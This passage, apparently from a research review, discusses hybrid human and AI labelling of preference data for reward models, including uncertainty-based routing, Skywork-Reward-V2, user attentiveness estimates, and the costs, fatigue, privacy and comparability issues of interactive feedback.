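On a dataset of chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. An AI judge preferred policies trained on the resulting data to the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when humans labelled every pair and 52.5% when the same number of human labels was placed at random.

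Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. In a test with five rounds, accuracy reached 87.7% with the full method but stayed at 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, because the few corrections were outnumbered by thousands of errors. The human labels and the labels used to measure accuracy both came from the existing dataset, so a misconception common among its labellers would have counted as the right answer.

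*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is. It sets the two cut-offs to keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability, and reports a 78.5% cut in labelling costs. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) divides labelling for online shopping in the same way, and identifies the items that both kinds of model fail on so that people can label them. These methods depend on an accurate measure of uncertainty, and on the deception tasks of Xu, Dahmani and colleagues the AI's confidence was no better than chance.

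*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example of slow, careful human judgement guiding automatic labelling on a large scale. Its human labellers could search the web, consult language models and have code run, but had to make the final decision themselves. Over eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs similar to those their reward model got wrong, and had language models label them using the human judgements as examples. Automatic filtering then extended the collection to 26 million pairs, and the largest reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. One careful judgement can therefore guide many labels, but a mistake in it can spread just as widely.

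Ordinary users could make comparisons cheaper still. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. Nobody pays them to pay attention, so Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different strength and watching how often each user picks the stronger model's answer:

P(choosing the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (its usual win rate - 0.5)

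If the stronger model wins 60% of comparisons, a fully attentive user picks it 60% of the time and someone clicking at random 50%. Telling these two apart takes about 150 choices from one user. The method could also discard people who prefer the weaker model for good reasons, such as its shorter answers.

None of these projects sent difficult cases to a debate or a reflective dialogue. The figures above for mixing votes with interaction are calculations, and nobody has yet tested such a scheme on real labellers.

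### Costs beyond the minutes

Interactive methods usually take longer to learn. Half an hour of training adds 50% to the time spent if someone labels for one hour, but only 2.5% if they label for twenty. Richer feedback therefore suits a stable team better than a crowd of people who each label for a few minutes. An expert also has to write worked examples and test questions.

Fatigue could cancel a small advantage from interactive feedback. If the accuracy of an interactive judgement fell from 82% to 78% over an afternoon, it would drop below that of five votes even in the misconception example. Short studies provide little evidence about this effect. The eight people who gave 100 ratings for Kharyal and colleagues rated their workload an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they did not try a richer method or work a full day. A developer could include pairs with known answers throughout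 a shift and compare labellers' accuracy on them in the first and last hours.

Free text also raises privacy problems that a click does not. A nurse explaining why kidneys matter might describe a patient, and a carer might mention a relative's illness. The developer then has to decide who may read the transcripts and how long to keep them, and check whether a model trained on them could repeat the details. Privacy can restrict who does the labelling too. Xu and colleagues note in their RLTHF work that a company may let only its own specialists see all of its data, so an outside firm cannot simply hire more labellers.

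Conversations make labels harder to compare. If one labeller asks about kidneys and another asks about dosage, they judge the same two answers with different information. Their disagreement may come from the conversations, but a majority vote would treat it as random error. Rating scales cause a milder form of this problem. Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Rescaling can partly correct for that difference, but it can't correct for a question that only one labeller asked.

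To keep labellers' judgements comparable, a developer could have every labeller judge the same few pairs alone before any conversation, and store each later verdict with its transcript. Labellers who differ on the shared pairs probably had different standards from the start. If they agree on those pairs but differ after their conversations, the developer can give them the same evidence and ask them to judge again.
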